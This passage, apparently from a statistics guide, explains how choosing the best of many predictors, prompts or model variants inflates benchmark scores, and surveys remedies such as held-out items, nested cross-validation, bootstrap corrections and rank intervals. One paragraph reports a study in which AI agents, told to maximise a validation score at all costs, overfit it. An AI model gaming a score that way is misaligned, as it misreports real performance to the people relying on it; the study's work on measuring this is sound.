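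If the company can't get new prompts, it can choose a predictor on half of its 1,000 prompts and score it on the other half. The final score then has a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points instead of ±2.8. The choice also gets slightly worse. If the predictors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, choosing on 1,000 prompts gives a predictor about 1.45 points better than average, and choosing on 500 gives one about 1.2 points better.

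Splitting the prompts doesn't make it easier to show that the winner beats B. Suppose A truly leads by 2.5 points and the other 24 predictors are equally good. Dunnett's test on all 1,000 prompts detects A's lead about 27% of the time. With a split, A wins on the first half about 63% of the time. When it does, an uncorrected test on the second half detects its lead 38% of the time, which gives 24% overall.

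Viakhirev and colleagues point out that a held-out score can't, on average, exceed the accuracy of the best candidate, because the chosen candidate can't be better than the best one. In their choice among eight configurations, scoring the winner on fresh items would have given a result 0.44 points below the best configuration's accuracy, instead of 3.1 points above it.

They also give a bound that needs no new items. If no two candidates' scores are negatively correlated, the expected excess is at most (M − 1)/M times the square root of the summed variances of the M scores. For the company's 25 predictors the bound is 7.0 points, which is too loose to subtract from the winner's score, because the expected excess is only 1.8 points with equal predictors and a correlation of 0.6.

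The held-out score is unbiased only the first time the held-out prompts are used. If the company dislikes A's result, tries the runner-up on the same prompts and reports the better of the two, it is selecting again. Baygin and colleagues call this test-set erosion and recommend getting a fresh test set after it happens. Selection and scoring need separate data even when no model is trained on the labelled items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separate labelled sets for choosing a prompt and for scoring it.

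Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The company chooses a predictor on the first half of the data and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. If it chooses a different predictor on each half, the average estimates the performance of the selection method, not of a single predictor.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation extends this idea to data that the company also uses for training. Suppose the company has a log of 5,000 prompts for M1 and no separate test set. It could proceed as follows:

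1. Split the log into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the other 4,000 prompts, run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of all 25 recipes. This is the inner loop. Pick the recipe with the best average score.
3. Retrain that recipe on all 4,000 prompts.
4. Score it once on the outer fold from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.
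6. To get a predictor to install, run the selection once more on the whole log and train the chosen recipe on all of it.

The outer loop might pick E4 with C2 in three rounds and E2 with C3 in the other two. The average in step 5 therefore estimates the performance of the whole procedure, "cross-validate 25 recipes on a log of this size, then train the best". The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) formally treats choosing a setting by cross-validation as a new training algorithm, and notes that a common mistake is to report the winning setting's cross-validation score as the new algorithm's performance.

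The estimate is probably a little pessimistic, because the predictor in step 6 trains on 5,000 prompts instead of 4,000. As in ordinary cross-validation, the spread of the five outer scores understates the uncertainty.

The number of training runs in the inner loop alone is outer folds × inner folds × configurations, according to *RobustModelMaker* (2026). For the company, that is 5 × 5 × 25 = 625 runs per language model, compared with 125 for ordinary cross-validation. This is feasible for small classifiers on ready-made embeddings, but not for large neural networks.

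Every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the cross-validation loops. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 60 random labels, so there is no real signal to find. Choosing the most promising features on the whole dataset before cross-validating gave 93.3% accuracy. Choosing them again within each training fold gave 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

Skipping the outer loop can bias the estimate by about as much as the differences between learning algorithms, according to a 2010 study by Cawley and Talbot that Viakhirev and colleagues cite. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a more recent study on a task like the company's, reports negligible bias. Its classifiers were trained on language models' internal activations to recognise correctness, with ten possible settings for the number of dimensions. For Qwen2-7B, nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.905 and standard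 cross-validation gave 0.910. For GPT-2-Large, the nested score was higher, at 0.788 against 0.761.

However, the standard version used a fixed setting of eight dimensions. The comparison shows that eight was a reasonable choice, but it doesn't measure how much the best of ten cross-validation scores would overstate performance.

### Repeated splits with a frozen shortlist

A single split wastes items and depends on how the items happen to fall. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that averages over many splits. They designed it for prompt optimisers, which may try dozens of candidates. SIREN starts once the search is over, with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search never used:

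1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with more weight for better candidates.
3. Score every candidate on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the ten results.
5. For the confidence interval, work out how much each item contributed to the result, both directly and by changing the weights. Then multiply the contributions by random numbers a few thousand times and measure how much the total varies.

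Step 2 uses weights instead of picking a winner because, when two candidates are nearly tied, a small change in the scores can switch the winner, which makes the interval unreliable. In a simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner near a tie, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time when it used weights.

The weights also mean that SIREN estimates the accuracy of a rule that picks a candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, with scores between 0 and 1. If the company's 25 predictors scored from 67% to 72%, the best would get a weight of 4.1% and the worst 3.9%. SIREN would then estimate almost the plain average accuracy of all 25, but a company installing A needs A's accuracy. Dividing the scores by 0.01 before computing the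 weights would give a predictor at 72% about 12 times the weight of one at 69.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with two prompt optimisers and four search budgets, for 176 cases. On average, the top score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and optimiser, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is the accuracy of the weighted rule, so most of the top score's gap is probably the ordinary difference between the best candidate and an average one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN.

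SIREN's intervals are also conditional on the shortlist. They don't include the variation from running the search again and getting different candidates.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Instead of keeping items away from the selection, an analyst can estimate the winner's excess from the same items and subtract it. Xu and colleagues do this with a bootstrap that redraws fewer items than the benchmark contains. With N items, it works like this:

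1. Draw m items with replacement, where m is smaller than N, and use the same draw for every model.
2. Find the model with the highest score on the drawn items.
3. Subtract that model's score on all N items from its score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat several thousand times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

In symbols, the adjustment is

√(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn items − the same model's score on all N items)

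The procedure treats the scores on all N items as the true accuracies, so step 3 measures only luck. Luck is √(N/m) times as large on m items as on N items, so step 4 scales it back down.

The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws all N items, underestimates the excess in the winner's score when models are nearly tied. Suppose two predictors are equally good, but one scores a point higher by chance. In the redraws, that point acts as a real advantage, so the same predictor wins too often and the effect of selection looks smaller than it is. Drawing fewer items increases the random variation in each redraw relative to that gap, so the wins are split more evenly.

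For two equally good predictors, the method's estimate averages 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true excess. For the ordinary bootstrap, where m = N, that is 71%. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9 by default, which is 501 for the company's 1,000 prompts and gives 82%. Setting m to N^0.6, or 63 prompts, gives 97%.

Drawing very few items has a cost when the gaps are real. Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks:

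| True gap | Winner's actual excess | Left after correction, m = 268 | Left after correction, m = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 1.2 points | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 points | about 0.01 points | −0.2 | −0.8 |

In the second row, the better model almost always wins and needs no correction, but the method still subtracts one, which is larger when m is small.

No general rule gives the best m. In further simulations with up to 100 models, every exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave an error within 8% of the lowest when the models were closely spaced. Smaller exponents did better when all the models were tied, and larger ones when they were far apart.

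### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The last column counts the models in the leading tier, which the benchmark can't clearly rank.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8 | 1.09 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5 | 0.63 | 5 |
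| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 1.11 | 2 |
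| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 1.90 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The adjustment exceeds one point on seven of the 14. Where the adjustment is small, the leader is usually clear. The leader on the pooled LiveBench tasks came first in 99% of the redraws.

The SWE-bench Verified data are a snapshot from February 2026. The adjustment lowers the two tied leaders to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues give tied systems the same adjustment, so the figure of 0.90 points is the average for first and second place. For first place alone, the adjustment is 1.12 points. By their planning formula, this benchmark would need about 2,500 tasks to keep the expected excess below half a point, and about 10,000 to keep it below a quarter of a point.

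The tiers come from the same redraws. Each system gets an interval of positions that contains at least 80% of its ranks across the redraws. Going down the leaderboard, a system joins the current tier if its interval and those already in the tier all share at least one position. The two leaders each have an interval from 1 to 6, the third-placed system has one from 1 to 7, and the intervals of all 13 systems in the first tier include position 6. The two leaders came first in 31% and 29% of the redraws, and the third-placed system came first in 26%.

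The size of a tier depends heavily on the chosen level. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 systems at 80%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Resampling by code repository, so that tasks from one repository stay together, shrinks the 80% tier from 13 systems to 4 but hardly changes the adjustment. Part of that drop may occur because this version adds the noise of a 500-task benchmark, while the standard version ranks the systems on only 268 tasks. There are also only 12 repositories, so Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test.

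To check the adjustments, each benchmark was split in half at random 200 times, and the models were ranked on one half and rescored on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. For second to fifth place, the error fell by about half. The correction cut the error from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but it left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error on LiveBench Instruction Following and overshot by 1.6 points on Tau2 Airline. The last two benchmarks have only 50 tasks each, so each half had 25.

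The audit accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues took the models' answers and the judges' marks as given, so it leaves out the variation that would come from rerunning the models or the judges. They note that the method doesn't correct for score inflation from training on benchmark questions, repeated submissions or selective reporting. They also note that the correction can be too small or too large when the gaps between models are about the size of the noise.

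### The best of many prompts

How fast the excess grows depends on how different the candidates are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the excess for 1 to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 items, using two small language models and three text classification tasks. The excess grew with more prompts and shrank with more items. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the best of 100 prompts on 100 items scored 8.8 points too high.

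The study also estimated the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same excess. By this measure, the company's 25 predictors with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about six independent ones. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts were equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, with an effective number 2% to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases.

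These findings are hard to reconcile. On 100 items, a score's standard error is at most five points, so an excess of 8.8 points would require at least about 16 independent candidates. The effective number is therefore best treated as a rough guide. Still, a correction based on it had the lowest mean squared error of the six approaches compared, or tied for it, while a correction based on the full number of candidates did worse than no correction.

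The gain expected from luck when picking the best of k candidates is often approximated as √(2 ln k) standard errors, which is too high for small k and can also make a correction too large. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated that a prompt optimiser that tried nine candidates on 100 questions would gain 3.8 points from luck alone, which matches this approximation. The exact expected maximum for nine candidates is 1.49 standard errors, or 2.7 points, close to the median of 2.6 in the study's own simulation.

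### Which remedy to use

Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true accuracies. All figures are in points.

| Correction | Average excess left in the top score | Typical error of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
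| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes sampling noise as well as bias. Repeated half-splits remove nearly all the bias, but their adjustments vary more from one benchmark to the next. None of the corrections reduces the typical error by much more than a fifth, because most of what remains is sampling noise that only more tasks could reduce. Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling, did badly here, probably because the 173 systems vary so much that pooling barely changes any of their estimates.

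In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments that compare several treatments and found that the best method depended on how much the treatments differed. The uncorrected score did best when they differed a lot, and cross-fitting did best when they were similar. Resampling methods often had low errors when the differences were moderate. Analysts rarely know in advance which case applies, so they usually have to choose a method based on the resources it needs and the purpose of the estimate.

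| Remedy | What it estimates | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, scored once | The chosen predictor's accuracy | New labelled items | The new items resemble future ones |
| Nested cross-validation | The selection and training procedure | Many more training runs | Every learned step is inside the loops |
| SIREN | A weighted mix of the shortlist | Items the search never used | The shortlist is fixed, and the weights match the rule in use |
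| m-out-of-N bootstrap | The average excess of the top position | Almost none | Independent items, and a suitable m |

New prompts are the company's best remedy if it can afford them, because it will install one particular predictor and wants to know that predictor's accuracy. Nested cross-validation fits better if the company retrains and chooses again every month.

Without new prompts, it can run the m-out-of-N bootstrap on the marks it already has. A rough calculation also gives a range. If all 25 predictors were equally good, with a correlation of 0.6, A's expected accuracy would be about 70.2%, which is 1.8 points below its score. If A were far better than the rest, its expected accuracy would be close to 72.0%. The lower figure is still about three points better than always predicting "right".

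## Trials that never appear in the results table

Corrections for selection work only if the analyst counts every predictor tried. The company's table lists 25 for M1. Suppose its engineers also tried two layers of each embedding model and two ways of pooling (combining a prompt's word vectors into one), and entered only the best of the four scores in each cell. They then chose A from 100 predictors. With equally good predictors and a correlation of 0.6, that raises the average excess in the top score from 1.8 points to 2.3. The lead over B required after a Bonferroni correction rises from 3.3 points to 3.7. Four versions of one pairing are probably more strongly correlated than 0.6, so the true increases are somewhat smaller.

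Engineers rarely think of such choices as experiments. Trying several decision thresholds on the test prompts is a search, and so is training with five random seeds and keeping the best, or computing accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score and leading with the best-looking one. Averaging the five seeds is not a search, because nobody picks a winner. If the three metrics gave independent tests, a useless predictor would reach significance at the 5% level on at least one of them 14% of the time. An abandoned run also counts as a trial if the company would have reported it had it gone well.

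Some choices leave much more room for selecting a favorable result than others. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% on MMLU. On a safety benchmark where language models judged the answers, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. A researcher who tried several judges on that benchmark without reporting it could move the result far more than one who tried several wordings.

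### The better of two layers

Some benchmark protocols have researchers try several options and report only the best result. Rannon and Burstein (2026), in *Optimizing protein tokenization*, trained five protein language models that differ in how finely they distinguish amino acids, from the usual 20 letters down to two. They scored the models on 14 tasks from the Diverse Genomic Embedding Benchmark. Under its protocol, researchers test embeddings from a model's middle and final layers and report the better score for each task, so the 70 reported scores were selected from 140.

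If two layers are equally good and the noise in their scores is independent, the better score is 0.56 standard errors too high on average. Averaging over 14 tasks reduces the noise but not this excess, which is positive on average in every task. The excess is then about twice the standard error of the average. If the two layers' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would still be about one standard error of the average.

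All five models get the same two chances, so the protocol probably inflates their totals by similar amounts. The 12-letter model leads the 20-letter model by 0.35 to 0.347, although the 20-letter model did best on eight of the 14 tasks. A gap of 0.003 is too small to support a ranking. Rannon and Burstein state the rule openly, so readers can allow for it, but these totals are not comparable with those of a study that fixed the layer in advance.

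Choosing which layer to use can add several points of test accuracy. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained simple classifiers on activations from many places inside vision and language models, in more than 144,000 runs. They tested eight places in every layer, which gives 192 candidates in a 24-layer model. For four vision models of the same size, choosing the place with the highest test accuracy on each dataset gained 1.7 to 4.4 points on average over the customary final output. Using one fixed place for all datasets gained 0.4 to 2.3 points. Part of the difference between these gains is real, because different layers suit different datasets, and part is luck. The researchers therefore treat the larger gain as an upper bound that requires access to the test results. They also chose the fixed place after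 seeing these results, so its gain may be slightly inflated too.

### When everyone searches equally

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how tuning on the test data affects model rankings. On each of five benchmarks, they trained eight neural networks with 30 random hyperparameter settings each, and repeated this 30 times with fresh data splits, for 36,000 models in all. In each repetition, they picked each network's best setting once by its score on separate validation data and once by its test score.

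| Benchmark | Gain from tuning on the test set | Networks that overtake a rival if only they do it | Networks that overtake a rival if all do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digits as signals) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another) | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 |

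When every network had the same search, the scores rose together and the leader never changed. The only two swaps were between neighbours that differed by 0.3 points or less. An unequal search distorted the ranking much more, and 18 of 40 networks overtook at least one rival. A researcher who tunes a new method for weeks and runs the old one with default settings creates the same imbalance. The equal-search result covers 30 random settings per network, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that search methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

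### Logging the search

The simplest way to keep a log is to have the company's script save a record automatically whenever it scores a predictor on the test prompts. The record can include the date, embedding, layer, pooling method, classifier, settings and seed, along with the mark on every prompt. The company can use these marks to run the Romano-Wolf method or the m-out-of-N bootstrap over all 100 predictors, so that near-copies and hopeless candidates add little to the correction. If it has only the number of predictors tried, it has to use Bonferroni.

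The published report should then give:

- the number of configurations behind each cell, and whether the baseline got as many
- the data that decided each choice
- the runs the company abandoned, and why
- the scores of every configuration, in an appendix

Choices the company makes by cross-validation on its training log don't use the test prompts, so they don't add to the family of comparisons. If nobody recorded the trials that did use the test prompts, the safest remedy is to score the chosen predictor on new prompts.

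### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders cannot see a developer's log of trials, and the developer may have reasons not to publish it. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public votes. A user writes a prompt, sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and looked for models tested under private names. They found 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A provider could test several variants and publish only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

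"The Leaderboard Illusion" also describes a test of this practice on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of one small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. The paper also uses a simulation to estimate how much a provider gains by publishing only the best of many variants. The text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but the summary of the same section gives about 100 points for ten.

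LMArena's organisers disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and noted that it fades as new users vote. They also said that any provider may test variants and that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed luck in the votes with real differences between variants. The size of its result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

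The organisers' figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score's standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally strong variants would score about 14 points too high. But early scores are noisier. The intervals for the two identical copies imply standard errors of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally strong variants would score about 20 points too high, enough to move it past several models. New votes reduce this excess only gradually, and half of it remains once a model has as many new votes as it had during selection.

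At the time, LMArena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so the first public score could consist entirely of the votes used to choose which variant to release. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, as Meta had with 27, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Scores from a provider that tested ten would not get the label, even though picking the best of ten could still add about 12 points by luck at 2,000 votes per variant.

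*The Leaderboard Illusion* established that private testing was widespread and very unequal across providers, and the organisers didn't dispute the count of 27 variants. It did not establish that luck adds 50 or 100 points, and the organisers showed that the gain is modest and temporary when votes keep arriving. Their defence of choosing the better model holds for a user who wants to know how good the published model is. It doesn't hold for a reader who takes the ranking as evidence of whose methods are better, since one provider may have picked from 27 candidates and another may have submitted only one. A variant chosen because Arena's voters liked it may also be no better elsewhere. The paper recommends publishing every private score permanently and capping the variants each provider can test, for example at three at a time.

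### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a provider tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. Their question resembles the "file-drawer number" of the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who asked in 1979 how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

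In their model, a provider scores k variants in private and submits the best, which then leads a fixed rival by z standard errors. The null hypothesis is that none of the variants truly beats the rival. Each variant's lead consists of luck that all the variants share and luck of its own. If any two leads have a correlation of r, the chance that at least one of k equal variants leads by more than z is

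average over G of [1 − Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k]

G is the shared luck, drawn from a standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from that curve falls below x. For any fixed G, the remaining luck is independent across variants, so we can multiply their probabilities of staying below z. This is the calculation behind Dunnett's test, except that r can differ from 0.5.

If each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, r equals the correlation between the variants' scores. A single variant needs z above 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The best of 27 variants needs 2.77 if their scores have a correlation of 0.42, which is the threshold for 19 independent tries. If the correlation is 0.86, it needs 2.31, the threshold for five independent tries, because more similar variants give the provider fewer separate chances of a lucky score. A Bonferroni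 correction for 27 variants would require 2.90 whatever the correlation.

The sensitivity curve inverts this calculation, giving the largest k at which the lead is still significant for each assumed correlation. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard leads by 2.61 standard errors, and the next table shows its curve. The last column adjusts for the fact that the analyst estimated the standard error and the correlation with the rival from the winner's own data.

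| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the lead survives | After allowing for estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The curve uses the lowest correlation instead of the average. In a family of near-copies with one very different variant, the average is high, but the different variant still gives the provider a real second chance. A lead that survives shows that at least one variant beats the rival, though not necessarily the submitted one.

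The correction depends on the correlation between the scores the leaderboard ranks by. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). Pooling all the questions gave a typical correlation of 0.90 between two variants. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark's accuracy equal weight. GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its accuracy has about ten times the noise variance and accounts for 91% of the noise variance in the combined score. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K (0.40) than on MMLU (0.94), so the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. Using 0.90 instead would make the correction far too lenient.

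For a claim about new subjects, the correlation is higher, at 0.92. Yang and Chen got this figure by resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, which made MMLU the source of most of the noise.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims that one model beats the one ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary uncorrected test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to be close, so hidden selection matters for very few of these claims. The next table shows those three claims and two from the leaderboard's second version. The last two columns assume 27 hidden variants, the number found on Chatbot Arena.

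| Version and rank | Lead in standard errors | Significant after Bonferroni | Significant if correlations are at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1 | 2.61 | No | No |
| First, 2 | 3.26 | Yes | Formula doesn't apply |
| First, 3 | 1.81 | No | No |
| Second, 1 | 2.44 | No | No |
| Second, 4 | 3.01 | Yes | Yes |

The formula fails for the second row because that model's scores correlate so strongly with its rival's (0.87) that the correlation of 0.56 among its own variants falls outside the formula's range.

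Nobody outside the provider can check the assumed correlation. In 12 public families of related models, the lowest correlation between two members was 0.565, but it was as low as 0.28 in the families Yang and Chen trained themselves. They found correlations near zero on Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets its own votes, so each hidden variant increases the chance of a lucky lead most there. The method also assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set, and publish the curve beside the score.

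Repeated attempts are common, even counting only public submissions. Organisations submitted an average of six models each to the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 68% submitting at least two and 3.2% submitting 27 or more.

### Test sets used for years

When developers design each new model after seeing how the last one scored, the models depend on the test set and the usual error bars no longer apply. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, flip every answer in the sets that score below 50%, and take a majority vote across all 1,000 sets. The vote would score about 79% on that test and about 50% on any other.

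In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, in which a leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Most random submissions therefore reveal nothing. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares the test set sizes required. Answering every query accurately requires a test set that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder requires one that grows only with the logarithm. Going from 100 submissions to a million therefore requires a test set 100 times as large without the Ladder, but only three times as large with it.

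Two studies in 2019 then found less overfitting than theory had led people to fear. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but models kept roughly the same order, and most of the drop came from differences in the new images. Roelofs and colleagues found little severe overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Mania and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between models, because a thousand similar models carry about the same risk of overfitting a test set as a smaller number of independent ones. Blum and Hardt had earlier suggested that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

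In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. A second agent could largely reproduce the results from the training data and a 32-token description of the winning approach. The researchers conclude that successful approaches are short lists of familiar choices, which have little room to encode the quirks of particular test items. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

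The Ladder protects less well when a benchmark has many columns, because a submission can set a new record under one weighting of the columns and not under others. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square-root rate. They also tested an attack on four public benchmarks of language models. The attacker submitted up to 32,768 random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the attacker received feedback only on overall records, it came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when it received task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

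Few developers would behave like this attacker, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary work. But the company's engineers get more information than either kind of feedback provides, because they see results for four language models on several metrics and a mark for every prompt. If they read the prompts that A got wrong before designing its successor, the old test set can no longer give the successor an unbiased score.

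## Reporting ranks and ties

Benchmark tables usually list predictors in order of score, with an error bar on each. Readers want to know which predictor is best and how certain the ranking is, but the error bars don't show either.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the company had tested only four predictors for M1: A (E4 with C2), B (E1 with C1, the one in use), D (E2 with C3) and F (E5 with C4).

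| Predictor | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0% | 69.2 to 74.8 |
| D | 70.0% | 67.2 to 72.8 |
| B | 69.5% | 66.6 to 72.4 |
| F | 65.0% | 62.0 to 68.0 |

A rank depends on all four predictors, but each interval describes only one predictor's accuracy. As in any paired comparison, you also can't tell from overlapping intervals whether two predictors are tied. D's interval overlaps F's, but D's five-point lead is 4.6 standard errors.

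*The Commercial Tax* (2026), a study of embedding models for retrieval, reports separate intervals but bases its conclusions on paired tests. With Holm's correction, the tests distinguished the top model, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, from 11 of its 12 rivals, all except NV-Embed-v2. Dunnett-type intervals gave the same result. The study notes that a second collection of documents could change the ranking.

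### From paired tests to rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of positions a model could truly hold, given the data. Neuhof and Benjamini build one from paired tests, as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of predictors, run a one-sided paired test of whether the first is better than the second. Four predictors give 12 ordered pairs.
2. Apply Holm's correction to all 12 p-values.
3. For each predictor, count how many others the tests show to be better and how many they show to be worse.
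4. The best rank it could hold is 1 plus the number shown to be better. The worst is the total number of predictors minus the number shown to be worse.

The table gives the six tests that follow the observed order. The other six run against it, so their p-values exceed 0.5.

| Claim | Only the first right | Only the second right | One-sided p-value | Holm threshold | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
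| A better than F | 93 | 23 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0042 | Yes |
| D better than F | 83 | 33 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| B better than F | 80 | 35 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| A better than B | 70 | 45 | 0.0099 | 0.0056 | No |
| A better than D | 67 | 47 | 0.031 | Already stopped | No |
| D better than B | 60 | 55 | 0.32 | Already stopped | No |

Three predictors are better than F and none is worse, so F's rank interval is 4 to 4. A, D and B are each better than one predictor and worse than none, so each has a rank interval of 1 to 3.

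These intervals have simultaneous coverage, so the probability that all four contain the true ranks is at least 95%. Marginal coverage is a weaker guarantee that applies to one predictor at a time. To get it, the company corrects only the tests that involve that predictor, with a 2.5% error rate for the three tests of whether the others are better and 2.5% for the three tests of whether that predictor is better.

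A's marginal interval is 1 to 2, because its p-value against B (0.0099) now only has to be below 0.025/2 = 0.0125. B's marginal interval is still 1 to 3, because the same p-value comes first in B's own set of tests, where it has to be below 0.025/3 = 0.0083 and is not. The two marginal intervals therefore reflect opposite decisions about the comparison between A and B.

Marginal coverage is enough for a reader who chose one predictor before seeing any scores. A reader who looks up a predictor's interval because it ranked first needs simultaneous coverage. Simultaneous intervals stay valid whichever predictors a reader picks after seeing the results, but they are usually wider.

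The correction sometimes changes little. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) includes an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes on 45 models. For about half of the models, the marginal intervals matched the range of ranks the leaderboard already printed, and for most of the rest they were wider. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place under both methods, while the next seven models all had intervals within ranks 2 to 8.

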